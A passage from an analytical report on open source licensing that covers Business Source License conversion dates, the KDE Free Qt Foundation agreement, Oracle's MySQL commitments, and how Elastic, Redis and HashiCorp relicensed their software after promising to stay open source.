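| 24.02 | April 10, 2027 |
| 24.08 | September 9, 2027 |

MariaDB's older policy set a four-year wait before conversion. In 2024 it shortened the wait to three years, including for series it had already published. A licensor can bring a published date forward but not postpone it, so users never have to wait past the date in their own copy.

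Giving each series a single conversion date makes more difference than shortening the delay by a year. A bug fix published 18 months into a series now converts after another 18 months instead of 48.

### How useful is three-year-old code?

Old MaxScale code is quite useful. Version 21.06 already had the three functions that Wikman presented as the core of the product: sending writes to the main database server while spreading reads over the copies, promoting a copy if the main server fails, and replaying transactions that the failure interrupted. In June 2024, a company could use those functions on any number of servers without paying.

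But such code has to keep working with newer software. One bug listed in the September 2025 release notes kept the component that monitors the database servers from reading a setting reported by MariaDB 12.0.2, a newer version of the database. If MariaDB had still been abandoning converted versions, users of the GPL branch would have had to find and fix such bugs themselves.

There is reason to expect converted code to be of limited use. In their survey, Schoen and colleagues found some evidence that delayed publication works best for vendors of fast-moving software, whose customers will pay for the latest features. If a year-old version would suit most users, fewer of them have a reason to pay. A company whose old versions are valuable therefore has a motive to drop the delay model, either by opening its code immediately or by keeping it closed. Ghostscript's owner dropped the model in 2006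 and began to release each version under the GPL and a commercial license at once. Its paying customers, mostly makers of embedded products, were paying to avoid the GPL's obligations, and the delay had made little difference to them.

No major fork of a BSL program appears to have started from code that had reached its Change Date. The fork of Terraform started from the last open version, as did Apache Pekko, which continues from Akka 2.6. People who object to a license change have no reason to wait three or four years when an open version is already available, and by the time the first BSL version converts, their fork contains several years of its own work.

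Conversion is more clearly useful when a developer stops working on a program. Schoen and colleagues describe searchcode-server, a code search program whose author used a homemade license similar to the BSL. Nobody has added to the code since 2020, so all of it has apparently become GPL software. Onivim 2, a text editor, had an open version that ran 18 months behind the main one. When development stopped in 2021, the whole program moved to the MIT license. Users of both programs have the right to continue the work, which is what supporters of delayed licenses promise, but neither case shows that anyone has done so.

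### MaxScale 25.01 and CockroachDB 24.3

In January 2025, MariaDB announced that MaxScale 25.01 and later versions would have a closed source commercial license, while older versions would remain under the BSL. MariaDB had created the BSL, and MaxScale was the first product it applied the license to. MariaDB said that MaxScale had always been part of its tools for large enterprises, that these enterprises had helped develop the new features, and that the change would let it put more resources into the product.

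The new license has no conversion date. MariaDB's terms (2025) forbid customers to modify MaxScale, pass it on or try to derive its source code, which the company treats as a trade secret. Customers may use the program only with MariaDB products they have bought a subscription for, and must stop when the term ends. They also need written approval to share performance test results with anyone else.

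Only four months earlier, Wikman's talk had included a chart of future conversions, which showed version 25.02 starting under the BSL and later becoming GPL. A chart in a developer's slides is a plan rather than a commitment, so the change is best labeled "withdrawn for future versions". Still, someone who chose MaxScale in late 2024 because of that talk would have been misled about the next release's licensing, though not about that of the version they installed.

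The last stable BSL series is therefore 24.02, which converts on April 10, 2027. Series 24.08 seems never to have got past testing, since MariaDB (2024) lists only a beta from August 28, 2024. Wikman gives September 9, 2027 as the conversion date for that series, and under the four-year limit the beta would convert by August 28, 2028 in any case. In March 2025, two months after the switch, MariaDB's public repository still showed the same Change Dates for versions 21.06 to 24.02.

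Cockroach Labs had announced its own change five months before MariaDB. Its *Evolving our self-hosted offering and license model* (2024) complained that a growing number of large businesses ran the free edition of its database in production and needed little support because the software had become so reliable. The company was therefore ending the free edition with version 24.3 in November 2024. A single replacement edition would be free for individuals, students and businesses with annual revenue below $10 million, and larger companies would pay after a 30-day trial. It's FOSS's *Now CockroachDB Ditches Open-Source License* added that users of the free plan could not turn off telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data to the company.

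CockroachDB's source code remains public under a license that SiliconANGLE (2024) calls the CockroachDB Software License. According to Finally FOSS, that license has no delayed conversion. Cockroach Labs had always said that a new release could have a new license, so it too withdrew the conversion promise for future versions without breaching it.

The company's treatment of patches is harder to defend, because it went back on a public statement about future ones. Cockroach Labs had said in its documentation that patches would convert together with their main release, and it listed May 16, 2026 as the date for version 23.1. The announcement also applied the new terms to new patch releases of version 23.1 and later. As a result, a 23.1 patch published in early 2025 did not convert on that date and has no later conversion date. Copies the company had already published under the BSL were unaffected.

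As a result, the Apache version of 23.1 contains fixes only from about the first 18 months after its release. The last BSL series, 24.2, came out in 2024, before 24.3. Its BSL releases therefore convert during 2027, by mid-November at the latest, with less than a year of fixes. Anyone maintaining one of these series as open source has to write later security fixes independently, the same difficulty that Fedora's packagers discussed. MariaDB, by contrast, kept MaxScale's older series under the BSL.

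This may also cause a new error in the tracker. Its notes place CockroachDB's license change at version 24.3 and do not mention the patches. If the script follows those notes, from November 2027 it will list patches that were never under the BSL as having converted to Apache 2.0.

Neither company blamed conversion for its decision. Cockroach Labs objected to large businesses using current versions without paying, and its BSL terms had allowed that from the first day, so a longer delay before conversion would not have helped. MariaDB's announcement did not mention the GPL versions of MaxScale, although the company had just committed to five years of free maintenance on each.

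### The sixteen projects since 2024

In January 2024, Schoen and colleagues listed sixteen well-known projects that had adopted the BSL. The next table gives the date when each project's first BSL code was due to open. Where the actual date is unknown, the table counts from when the project adopted the license. These estimates may be slightly early, because some projects published their first BSL release a few months after adopting it. The last column gives the most recent license on record for new versions and the year of that record.

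| Project | First BSL code due to open | License of new versions |
|---|---|---|
| MaxScale | January 2019 | Closed source (2025) |
| CockroachDB | October 2022 | CockroachDB Software License (2026) |
| Sentry | November 2022 | FSL (2026) |
| ZeroTier | By August 2023 | BSL (2024) |
| Materialize | February 2024 | BSL (2026) |
| Couchbase | March 2025 | BSL (2024) |
| Akka | September 2025 | BSL (2026) |
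| Memgraph | October 2025 | BSL (2024) |
| SurrealDB | December 2025 | BSL (2024) |
| ArcticDB | By January 2026 | BSL (2024) |
| DragonflyDB | May 2026 | BSL (2024) |
| Codecov | August 2026 | FSL (2026) |
| ReadySet | August 2026 | BSL (2024) |
| Terraform and other HashiCorp products | August 2027 | BSL (2026) |
| ArangoDB | October 2027 | BSL (2024) |
| evitaDB | By January 2028 | BSL (2024) |

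At least four of the sixteen have left the BSL. Sentry and Codecov moved to the FSL just before the survey came out. MaxScale and CockroachDB, the first two projects to adopt the BSL, switched to terms that don't include a conversion.

Finally FOSS still listed three under the BSL in November 2026: Materialize, Akka and HashiCorp's products (based on its entry for Consul). Some of the site's notes are out of date, so its listings are weaker evidence than current license files. The other nine were under the BSL in early 2024 and could have changed since, so four departures is a minimum.

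Thirteen of the sixteen have had at least one version reach its conversion date. HashiCorp's first BSL releases, including Terraform's, will not convert until August 2027.

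## Release promises backed by a contract, a regulator or only by custom

MariaDB and Cockroach Labs could drop conversion dates from new releases because the Business Source License binds a company only for versions it has already published. A promise about later versions is safer if someone outside the company can act when the company breaks it. The KDE desktop community has had that power over Qt, the toolkit its software is built on, since 1998.

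### The KDE Free Qt Foundation

Trolltech, then the owner of Qt, and KDE e.V., the nonprofit that represents KDE, set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation in Norway. According to KDE, the foundation's board has two voting members from KDE e.V. and two from Qt's owner, now called Qt Group. The KDE members' votes break ties, so the company can't block anything that needs only a simple majority.

Under the current contract, the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), the foundation already holds the rights it would need if the company stopped releasing open source versions. The company grants it a perpetual, irrevocable license to publish Qt under the BSD license, which is permissive, and under any other open source license the board picks. The grant extends automatically to each new open source release. The foundation agrees not to use this license until one of four things has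 happened:

1. Twelve months have passed since the last important open source release of Qt.
2. Twelve months have passed since the company released a version of Qt without a matching open source version.
3. Twelve months have passed since the company published unreleased work without making the source available under the agreed licenses.
4. The board has decided unanimously to use the license.

An "important" release has to include new functionality as well as bug fixes, so a token update would not restart the clock.

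The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and it can act only if the problem remains when the notice period ends. If the company started selling a new version on March 1, 2027, with no open source counterpart, the foundation could give notice on March 1, 2028, and publish under the BSD license from June 1. If the company released the missing version on May 31, the foundation could not act. The agreement is usually described as a twelve-month limit. The company does fall behind after twelve months, but the foundation cannot publish until at least fifteen months after the company's release.

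Releasing Qt under a BSD license would be a severe penalty. Schoen and colleagues explain that makers of closed products paid for Qt's commercial edition to avoid copyleft obligations. A BSD version would have no such obligations, so many of those customers would no longer need to pay.

The grant may have a gap, however. It covers open source releases, outside contributions and other work the company has published, but it is unclear whether code delivered only to paying customers counts as published. If it doesn't, the foundation could put the last open version under the BSD license but not the version the company was withholding. The grant also doesn't mention the Qt trademark, so the foundation might have to release the code under another name.

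Disputes go to the Oslo City Court. The company has accepted that money would not repair a breach and that the foundation may ask for a court order instead. The foundation has not needed one, and Schoen and colleagues found that there had never been a complete halt in development or an unreasonable delay.

### What counts as Qt

The contract also has to stop the company from evading the promise by moving valuable parts of Qt elsewhere. If the company moves existing functionality into another library, that library becomes part of Qt. The core libraries must stay available under both the GPL and version 3 of the LGPL, a weaker copyleft license that lets closed-source programs use a library.

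The Qt Company can't drop support for desktop Linux or Android. Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2016), in *Qt Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open*, announced that the 2015 contract added coverage of Windows, macOS, and Apple's and Microsoft's phone systems for as long as the company supports them. If it drops support for one of these, it must release the code specific to that platform under the BSD license.

The contract does not cover separate products, and the boundary between them and Qt is still unsettled. KDE e.V.'s *Report of KDE Free Qt Working Group + Foundation* (2025) lists clarifying "what is Qt and what is not" among the goals for the coming year.

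The contract defines desktop Linux as X11, the old system for drawing windows on a screen, or whatever successor the board chooses. Switching to Wayland, the modern replacement, would require the signatures of three-quarters of the board. On a board of four, at least one of Qt Group's members would have to sign, although KDE's page describes the switch as something the foundation can do without further negotiation.

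KDE will soon need that signature. Its desktop becomes Wayland-only with Plasma 6.8, and support for its X11 session ends in early 2027, according to KDE e.V.'s *Welcome to KDE’s Annual Report 2025*. Until the board acts, the contract's strongest guarantee applies to X11, which KDE is phasing out.

Other users of Qt benefit from the contract, but they depend on KDE to keep it in force. The company may terminate it if KDE disappears, stops using Qt, makes a substantial part of its software closed source or goes 24 months without an open source release.

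### How the contract survived three changes of owner

After buying Trolltech, Nokia signed a new agreement with the foundation in July 2009. Digia bought Qt in 2012, signed a letter accepting the existing terms that September, and negotiated its own agreement in April 2013. It then moved Qt into a new business, The Qt Company (later Qt Group), which accepted the terms in March 2015 and signed the present contract that December.

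An owner may not transfer the copyright in a way that would defeat the foundation's license unless the recipient first agrees to the contract, so these signatures did not depend on each buyer's goodwill. Nokia and Digia also remain responsible for earlier obligations that their successors cannot fulfill. The licenses that each owner granted on its releases remain in force after a new contract replaces the one under which it granted them.

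KDE says the agreements would also survive a bankruptcy. This is untested, because no owner has gone bankrupt while holding Qt. But the foundation would already hold a license to the existing open source releases, so it wouldn't have to persuade an administrator to grant one.

### The 2020 dispute over delayed releases

In January 2020, The Qt Company restricted Qt's long-term support releases to paying customers. These releases continue to fix bugs in a series after newer versions come out. Writing for the company in *Changes to Qt offering*, Knoll (2020) said that mainly large firms needed this support and that charging for it should help fund development.

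KDE and the company had by then been renegotiating their contract for two years. KDE wanted to remove the twelve-month allowance and require immediate open source releases, partly to get security fixes sooner. On April 8, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), one of KDE's two board members, told the KDE community in *Qt, Open Source and corona* that the company was instead thinking of using the allowance for every release. Schmidt-Wischhöfer reported that the company blamed the pandemic's pressure on short-term revenue and would reconsider only in exchange for concessions. The company reportedly knew that a general delay would in practice end outside contributions.

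The Qt Company published a brief denial, *Qt and Open Source*, which said the online discussions did "not reflect the views or plans" of the company. Bruhin (2020) quoted it on a Qt mailing list the next day. Managers could still have raised the idea in private and then dropped it, so the two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other.

The two sides reached no formal settlement. By September the talks had stalled, and Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), in *Annual Report about the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, complained of repeated U-turns by the company and pressure to accept far-reaching changes at short notice. KDE was waiting for the company to say how it wanted to continue. The 2015 contract remained in force, and the general delay never took effect.

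The Qt Company did delay the open source versions of its long-term support releases. In early 2021, it gave paying customers version 5.15.3, with close to 250 bug fixes, according to its announcement *Commercial LTS Qt 5.15.3 Released*. The open source version followed one day short of a year later. Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source* reports that the company had marked the code for release the previous November and kept it private until the deadline. Version 5.15.6 also became open source one day before its first anniversary, according to Phoronix's *Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released*.

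The contract allowed this because the company was still publishing new versions of Qt 6 as open source. Broulik (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, pointed out that the contract has no specific rule about major versions, although the company knew many users would be stuck on Qt 5 for a long time. The 5.15.3 fixes also went into Qt 6.1, but that was little help to programs that could not yet move to Qt 6, so KDE maintained its own collection of patches for 5.15.

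These releases count as "kept on time" because the contract set a firm deadline and the company met it with a day to spare. The claim in the survey by Schoen and colleagues that all of Qt now comes out under open source and commercial licenses simultaneously is too broad, since it doesn't account for the delayed patches. By 2025 KDE e.V. was reporting good relations with Qt Group and had begun to collect ideas for an updated agreement.

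### Oracle's undertakings on MySQL

A regulator can also extract promises about future versions. In 2009 Oracle, the largest seller of commercial databases, was trying to complete its $7.4 billion purchase of Sun Microsystems, which owned the open source database MySQL. US authorities approved the deal in August, but the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation because Oracle would be buying a possible competitor to its main product.

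On December 14, Oracle announced ten commitments that would last five years if the deal went through. eWeek's *Oracle Issues 10-Point Commitment to EC, MySQL Community* reproduced the list. Several commitments concerned storage engines, the interchangeable components that determine how MySQL stores data. Oracle promised to maintain the interface used by the engines that other firms sold. It also promised not to assert its copyright to make those firms buy a license or put their engines under the GPL, and to extend their existing commercial licenses for up to five years.

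Oracle also pledged to keep releasing future versions of MySQL under the GPL and to set up an advisory board of customers. It promised to spend more on MySQL research and development in each of the next three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its last fiscal year. InformationWeek's *Oracle Lifts Cloud Over MySQL Storage Engine Vendors* gave the spending pledge little weight, since Oracle would hardly have let MySQL hold up the whole merger if it planned to shut MySQL down. The pledge committed Oracle to at least $72 million over three years, less than the $100 million that its chief executive, Larry Ellison, had said Sun was losing each month because of the uncertainty.

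The legal status of these promises varied. The Commission singled out the "binding contractual undertakings to storage engine vendors" in a statement quoted in *The reaction of the EC to the Oracle announcement* (2009). A vendor with such a contract could enforce it, or use it as a defense if Oracle sued, but ordinary MySQL users had only a public announcement.

The European Commission did not make the pledges in that announcement legally binding. Its *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010) cleared the merger on January 21 under Article 8(1) of the EU's merger rules, which covers clearance without conditions. Had the Commission made the pledges a condition, it could have fined Oracle for breaking them. It did take them into account, and it noted that Oracle had already carried out some, according to International Business Times' *Oracle wins unconditional EU approval for Sun buy*.

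Nelson (2010), in *EC's Oracle, Sun text sets out 'self-enforcing' pledges despite 'striking' anticompetitive evidence*, found that the European Commission's decision on Oracle and Sun relied heavily on the pledges. "Self-enforcing" fairly describes Oracle's promise not to assert copyright, because a vendor could rely on it without further action by Oracle. The term fits badly with the promise to release new versions under the GPL, since Oracle had to publish each one itself.

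The Commission also drew confidence from the GPL, which let anyone fork MySQL's existing code. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal*, the Commission expected that such forks might in time restrain Oracle. This protection would outlast the five years because Oracle could not withdraw the GPL from published versions.

Widenius, MySQL's original developer, thought the time limit revealed Oracle's intentions. He argued in Monty Says' *Oracle gives only empty promises* (2009) that the gaps in the text had to be deliberate, since Oracle could afford the best lawyers. After five years, Oracle could stop developing an open source MySQL and demand that engine vendors pay for a license or open their code, even for products they had already shipped.

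Widenius was right about what the text allowed, but his worst case did not happen. Oracle did not close MySQL, and it kept its release promise on time by releasing versions 5.5 and 5.6 under the GPL during the term. The spending pledge would be much harder for outsiders to check without Oracle's internal accounts. When the term expired in January 2015, openlife.cc's *Oracle's 10 commitments to MySQL* (2015), a review by someone closely involved in the EU investigation, judged that the commitments no longer had much practical relevance. Oracle has since released further major versions under the GPL, including 8.0 in 2018.

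The pledges may not have caused this good record. Since 2015, Oracle has continued its GPL releases without any commitment to the Commission, which suggests that it had its own reasons to publish them.

### Ghostscript, id Software and Onivim 2

Some firms have released old code as open source for years although no outsider could force them to. L. Peter Deutsch, the author of Ghostscript, barred commercial redistribution of each version until he released it under the GPL about a year later. He did this because makers of fax software were shipping Ghostscript with their products and running it as a separate program, which the GPL let them do without paying or opening their own code. Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU free software project, accepted the compromise and used the older GPL versions in the GNU system.

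After Ghostscript's owner, Artifex, dropped the delay in 2006, it found other ways to earn money from the program. Deutsch recalled that it reserved some faster modules for paying customers and took legal action against the many companies violating the GPL. Some of those companies bought licenses, including for past use, which brought in substantial revenue.

The games developer id Software had no published schedule for releasing its source code. It released the code for Doom in 1997, four years after the game came out, and the code for Doom 3 in 2011, seven years after that game came out. The releases usually left out graphics and sound, so people who wanted to play the original game still needed a copy of it.

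The developers of the text editor Onivim 2 usually waited 18 months before making new code open source. When they stopped work in 2021, they put the whole editor under the MIT license, including code that was still within the delay. They could instead have left that code closed, because someone had to publish each delayed version.

These three cases make custom look more reliable than it is, because people remember the firms that released their code. Schoen and colleagues also describe a less successful arrangement at OPSI, where customers could pay for a new feature and use it before it was released to everyone. When the researchers looked, the project had no recent offers of this kind and was selling subscriptions to closed extensions instead.

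### Giving the project to a foundation

Under the Qt agreement, Qt Group keeps the copyright and sells commercial licenses, while the KDE Free Qt Foundation holds a license it can use in an emergency. A company can go further by handing its project to a nonprofit such as the Linux Foundation, where no single company controls a project's license.

According to Dolan, contributors to Linux Foundation projects usually keep their copyright and license their work on the project's terms. Less often, they sign a contributor license agreement with the foundation, which gives a nonprofit the broad rights that a company would otherwise receive. Either way, all the contributors would have to agree to a change of license. Dolan adds that a license designed to benefit one company would likely conflict with the purposes for which a US foundation is tax-exempt.

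A company that owns a project's trademark can publish a restricted version under the project's name, while people who want to continue the open version have to find another name and tell users about it. The Linux Foundation has for more than a decade required that it own its projects' trademarks, so the open project keeps its name if the original company leaves. A single company made each of the ten relicensing decisions that Dolan listed in October 2023. Several forks of relicensed programs, including OpenTofu, OpenSearch and the later Valkey, are now foundation projects.

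Even when a foundation owns a project, any company may build a closed product from the code and sell it under a different name if the license is permissive. A foundation also can't stop a company from withdrawing its developers, and a project that relied on them may slow down or stall even though its license stays the same. The project can also still move from one open source license to another, as LLVM's long relicensing shows.

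A foundation's independence also depends on its rules. If one company controls the board and employs most of the contributors, the need for contributors' consent is a weaker obstacle to relicensing, and users have to rely more on the foundation's bylaws and tax status. Dolan's claim that no foundation project had moved to a source-available license covers only "community-focused" foundations, and Dolan accepts that a foundation needs a diverse group of participants to work. A company that can't attract such a group, or that makes its money selling exceptions to a copyleft license, has good reason to keep its copyright, so its users would need a contract like KDE's.

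## How Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp changed their licenses

By the end of 2018, Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp had each stated on their websites that their main programs would keep their open source licenses. These statements were a few sentences long, and none of the companies gave users a contract like KDE's. Between January 2021 and March 2024, all three moved those programs to source-available licenses.

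### Elasticsearch, 2018 to 2021

Elasticsearch is a search engine that organizations run on their own data, and Kibana is a companion program that displays the results. Shay Banon released Elasticsearch in 2010 under the Apache License 2.0 and later co-founded Elastic to build a business on it. Elastic gave away the core and offered extra features in a closed-source package called X-Pack.

In February 2018, Banon announced that Elastic would publish the X-Pack code too, under a source-available license of its own. "We will remain an open source company," he wrote in Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), adding that all existing Apache-licensed code would keep its license. In April, Elastic went further on a page about X-Pack, saying it had not changed the license of the Apache-licensed code in Elasticsearch, Kibana, Beats and Logstash, "and we never will."

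AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* preserves the wording. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was Elastic's opponent in this dispute, but a reader of another blog independently copied the same sentence from Elastic's site.

AWS launched Open Distro, its own free distribution of Elasticsearch, in 2019. Banon replied in Elastic's *On "Open" Distros, Open Source, and Building a Company* that Elastic had kept its open source code under the same license and that its users could trust the company to keep its word.

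Elastic announced the change on January 14, 2021, according to Unix Tutorial's *Elastic Licensing and Elasticsearch Forks* (2021), less than three years after the April 2018 promise. From version 7.11, Elastic's ready-built copies of Elasticsearch and Kibana would be available only under the Elastic License. People who built the programs from source could choose between that license and the SSPL, according to LWN's *Banon* (2021). AWS noticed that Elastic had added a footnote to the April 2018 page reading "circumstances have changed."

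In its *License Change Clarification*, Elastic wrote that it had "moved the Apache 2.0 licensed source code" of Elasticsearch and Kibana to the new licenses, which it had said it would never do. Elastic did not argue that it had kept its promise to the letter, though it could have, since the code in version 7.10 and earlier is still under the Apache license.

Elastic kept the promise for Beats and Logstash, at least at first. Later in 2021, Elastic (2021) confirmed that it was not relicensing their Apache code, although it moved two libraries used by Kibana off the Apache license. But from version 7.13, Beats and Logstash checked whether they were connected to a genuine Elasticsearch server, and Elastic said that future client libraries would also fail early if they were not. A promise about licenses does not prevent such checks, but it helps users indirectly, because the Apache license lets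 anyone remove the check from the Apache code and publish the result.

Elastic also considered terms like those of the Business Source License (BSL), under which each version would have returned to the Apache license after three or four years. It instead chose Elastic License 2.0, which has no conversion date. That license lets people use and change the software but bars them from offering it as a managed service, bypassing its license keys or removing its notices.

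### Redis, 2018 to 2024

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for fast access. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, published it in 2009 under the permissive BSD license. Redis Labs, a company that later renamed itself Redis, hired Sanfilippo and sponsored his work on the database.

In August 2018, Redis Labs changed the license of its add-on modules to one that forbids selling them. Many people thought the license of Redis itself had changed, so on August 22 the company published a correction, *Redis’ License is BSD and will remain BSD*, in which its co-founder, Shoolman, wrote, "It is BSD and will always remain BSD." Sanfilippo (antirez) also wrote that Redis "is, and will remain, BSD licensed," and argued that a decade of collective work should be as widely available as possible. McArthur (2018) passed Sanfilippo's statement on to the developers of OpenStack, a large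 open source project, the same day in *Redis licensing terms changes*.

Redis dropped the BSD license on March 20, 2024 (Kelley, 2024, *Redis Renamed to Redict*), just under five years and seven months after Shoolman's post. From version 7.4, users could choose between the SSPL and the Redis Source Available License (RSALv2), which forbids selling the software or offering it to others as a managed service.

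Redis acknowledged in its announcement that the program would no longer be open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The company mentioned a "desire to maintain the BSD license" but not its earlier statement that the program would always have that license. Sanfilippo had stepped down as maintainer in 2020.

### What HashiCorp had promised

HashiCorp's best-known product is Terraform, which sets up servers and other cloud resources from written descriptions. On August 10, 2023, the company moved Terraform and seven other products, including Vault and Consul, from the Mozilla Public License (MPL) to the BSL for all future releases (HashiCorp, 2023).

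HashiCorp had never used a word like "never" or "always" about its licensing. It came closest in a post that co-founder Mitchell Hashimoto wrote, no later than December 2018, to introduce its contributor license agreement (CLA). Hashimoto wrote that HashiCorp was "committed to keeping all our open source software licensed under the same license," which for most projects was the MPL, and was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes."

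The web page for the CLA gave a similar assurance, asking contributors to sign "to ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses" (LWN, *HashiCorp's license change*, 2023). By August 2023, the ending had changed to "source code-available licenses", according to *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023).

It is fair to call HashiCorp's statement a promise. Although "committed to keeping" could describe company policy at the time, both "keeping" and "remain" refer to the future, and HashiCorp used them to persuade people to sign an agreement that gave it more power over their code. The promise was weaker than the other two because it didn't say how long the commitment would last, and HashiCorp broke it more than four and a half years later.

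### How the companies made the change

The next table shows the steps for each company's main program. The Terraform version numbers come from Voss.

| | Elasticsearch | Redis | Terraform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old license | Apache 2.0 | BSD | MPL 2.0 |
| Company's rights to outsiders' code | CLA | The BSD license itself | CLA |
| Last open series or version before the change | 7.10 | 7.2 | 1.5.7 |
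| First version under new terms | 7.11 | 7.4 | 1.6.0 |
| New license | Elastic License or SSPL | RSALv2 or SSPL | BSL |
| Client libraries | Still open source, with a check for genuine Elasticsearch | Still open source | Nearly all still under the MPL |

Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp announced their new terms without first collecting their contributors' consent, which OpenSSL and LLVM spent years doing. Many critics blamed contributor license agreements (CLAs) for making this possible. In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, DeVault (2021) pointed out that the program's 1,573 contributors still owned their copyrights, and called the CLA a loophole that Elastic had created for this purpose from the start.

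Elastic probably didn't need the loophole. IanKelling (2021), in *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, argued that anyone can add restricted code to an Apache-licensed program and publish the combination. Mitchell later made the same argument about the MIT license. Redis did this with its BSD-licensed code. More than 700 people had contributed to Redis, according to Willison (2024) in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing*, and it began to require a CLA only when it changed the license.

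HashiCorp's CLA mattered most. The MPL is a copyleft license that applies file by file, so anyone who distributes a modified MPL file must keep it under the MPL. Without the CLA, HashiCorp could have put the BSL on new files but not on existing files that outsiders had helped write.

None of the companies tried to revoke the licenses on old versions, but they differed in how they treated future fixes to those versions. Redis said it would keep providing critical security patches under the BSD license until it released version 9.0. This was a new promise, and Redis controlled when it would end. HashiCorp told vendors of competing services that they could not use its future releases, bug fixes or security patches.

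### The companies' case

All three companies complained that others were making money from their software without paying for its development. Elastic and Redis blamed the large cloud providers. HashiCorp said it worked closely with those providers, and instead blamed unnamed "other vendors" for giving back little of substance.

Elastic mostly objected to Amazon's use of its name. In 2015, Amazon launched a hosted product called Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and Amazon's chief technology officer tweeted that it was a collaboration with Elastic. Banon denied this in *Amazon*, Elastic's post explaining the license change. He also accused Amazon of distributing code that a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial product.

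A year later, Banon told VentureBeat that selling the Apache-licensed software as a service had been "perfectly fine and legal". The problem was that customers could not tell Amazon's product from Elastic's. Elastic had sued over the trademark in 2019, but the case was moving slowly, and changing the license was a way to resolve the problem faster. The change worked in that Amazon forked Elasticsearch under a new name. The companies settled the trademark case in February 2022.

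Redis complained more directly about money. Most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which it accused of turning its work into a commodity. It also wanted to merge the core with its restricted modules because maintaining several editions under different licenses had become a burden.

These business problems were real but not new. Amazon had been selling hosted Elasticsearch for about two and a half years when Elastic wrote "we never will". In the post promising to keep the BSD license, Redis (2018) complained that cloud providers had for years sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of services based on code they had not developed. Both companies knew about the threat when they made their promises, so changed circumstances are a weak excuse. Elastic could reply that Amazon's conduct got worse after April 2018, particularly with Open Distro, but Banon was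 still citing the unchanged license as a reason to trust Elastic after Open Distro appeared.

RedMonk's *Cockroach and the Source Available Future* (2019) raises a similar objection to Cockroach Labs' claim that big technology platforms had only recently begun to offer other companies' open source products as services. AWS had been selling hosted MySQL since 2009.

The complaint that others contributed too little is easier to defend for Elastic and HashiCorp than for Redis. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied who wrote the code in all three projects and found that employees of Elastic and HashiCorp had made almost all the contributions to Elasticsearch and Terraform. In its defense, AWS listed nine changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch and more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the open source library Elasticsearch is built on. Nine changes is a small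 number for a company that was selling Elasticsearch to its own customers. Redis, by contrast, had significant contributors who worked elsewhere. It could say it sponsored most of the development, but other companies had helped build the program it was restricting.

### MongoDB, which made no known promise

MongoDB changed its license before any of the three, moving its database from the AGPL to the SSPL, a license it had written, in October 2018. Anyone who offers an SSPL program to others as a service must publish the source code of the entire service, including the software that manages, monitors, backs up and hosts it. MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative for approval, then withdrew it after objections.

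The new license did not stop AWS from competing with MongoDB. In January 2019, AWS launched DocumentDB, a compatible product that it had been developing for years and that contained none of MongoDB's code. RedMonk concluded that a license cannot fully protect a company from a cloud provider with enough reason to write its own version.

MongoDB is not known to have promised to keep the AGPL, so critics could object to the new terms but could not accuse it of breaking a promise. Its old offer counts as "withdrawn for future versions", as do those of Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp. Those three companies also gave separate assurances, which count as "broken".

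### Did users lose anything?

Defenders of relicensing often say that the companies took nothing away. During the argument over HashiCorp, Mitchell said that all the old releases of HashiCorp, Elastic and MongoDB remained available on their original terms, and that none of the companies claimed otherwise. Mitchell was right about the licenses. AWS told its customers that Elastic's license change affected none of the 18 Elasticsearch versions it then offered, and it based its fork on version 7.10.

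But the reply doesn't address the promise. The licenses already gave users a right to the old versions, so if Shoolman had meant only that published copies of Redis would stay under the BSD license, the word "always" would have added nothing. The assurances were valuable because they covered future versions, and the companies released those under different licenses.

Some people say they relied on the companies' licensing promises. InfoQ (2021) quotes Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of the database company Percona, who called Elastic's promise an important factor for many contributors. Hull, in *Not So Open Any More*, reported that contributors were quoting another Elastic promise, to use the Apache license "now and always". Neither source measures how many people would have acted differently without the promises. Foster's findings suggest that few outsiders contributed to Elasticsearch or Terraform,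 so most of the people who relied on them were probably users. *Relicensing and Rug Pulls*, an essay on the Redis change, counts relicensing as a "rug pull" only if someone had relied on the earlier terms.

The web agency 10up, one such user, ran ElasticPress.io, a hosted WordPress search service built on Elasticsearch. WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* describes 10up weighing a move to Amazon's fork. The agency could legally keep running version 7.10, but a service open to the internet needs security fixes, so staying on an old version would not have worked for long.

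Elastic said the vast majority of its users would notice no difference, since more than 90% of downloads in the previous three years had already been under the Elastic License. That is probably true, but the other downloads were of the Apache-only edition, and the people who chose it are the most likely to have cared about the promise.

HashiCorp's BSL terms for Terraform allowed commercial use unless it competed with HashiCorp. OpenTF, a group of companies and developers, objected in a manifesto that nobody could be sure what "competitive" meant or whether its meaning would change as HashiCorp added products. Redis addressed this question in its FAQ, saying that if it entered a market where somebody already had a product, that product could keep using any version of Redis released before the new offering. Unless the license text contains the same protection, users who depend on that answer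 are again relying on a company's public statement.

The reply that old versions stay open does not apply to one small group of contributors, those whose code HashiCorp had not yet merged when it announced its license change. An LWN reader, roffey, pointed out that some people had signed HashiCorp's CLA and submitted code before the announcement, expecting it to be released under the MPL. If HashiCorp merged that code afterward, its first release would be under the BSL, and no older version would contain it.

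The companies' better defense is that they never owed anyone free work indefinitely. Users received new open source versions of Elasticsearch for almost three years after the promise, and of Redis for more than five. Riehle, who studies open source businesses, argued in *Two types of open source communities* that Elastic had fooled nobody, because it had been a commercial company from the beginning. Riehle thought a vendor would be at fault only if it broke its promises, and had not seen Elastic make any.

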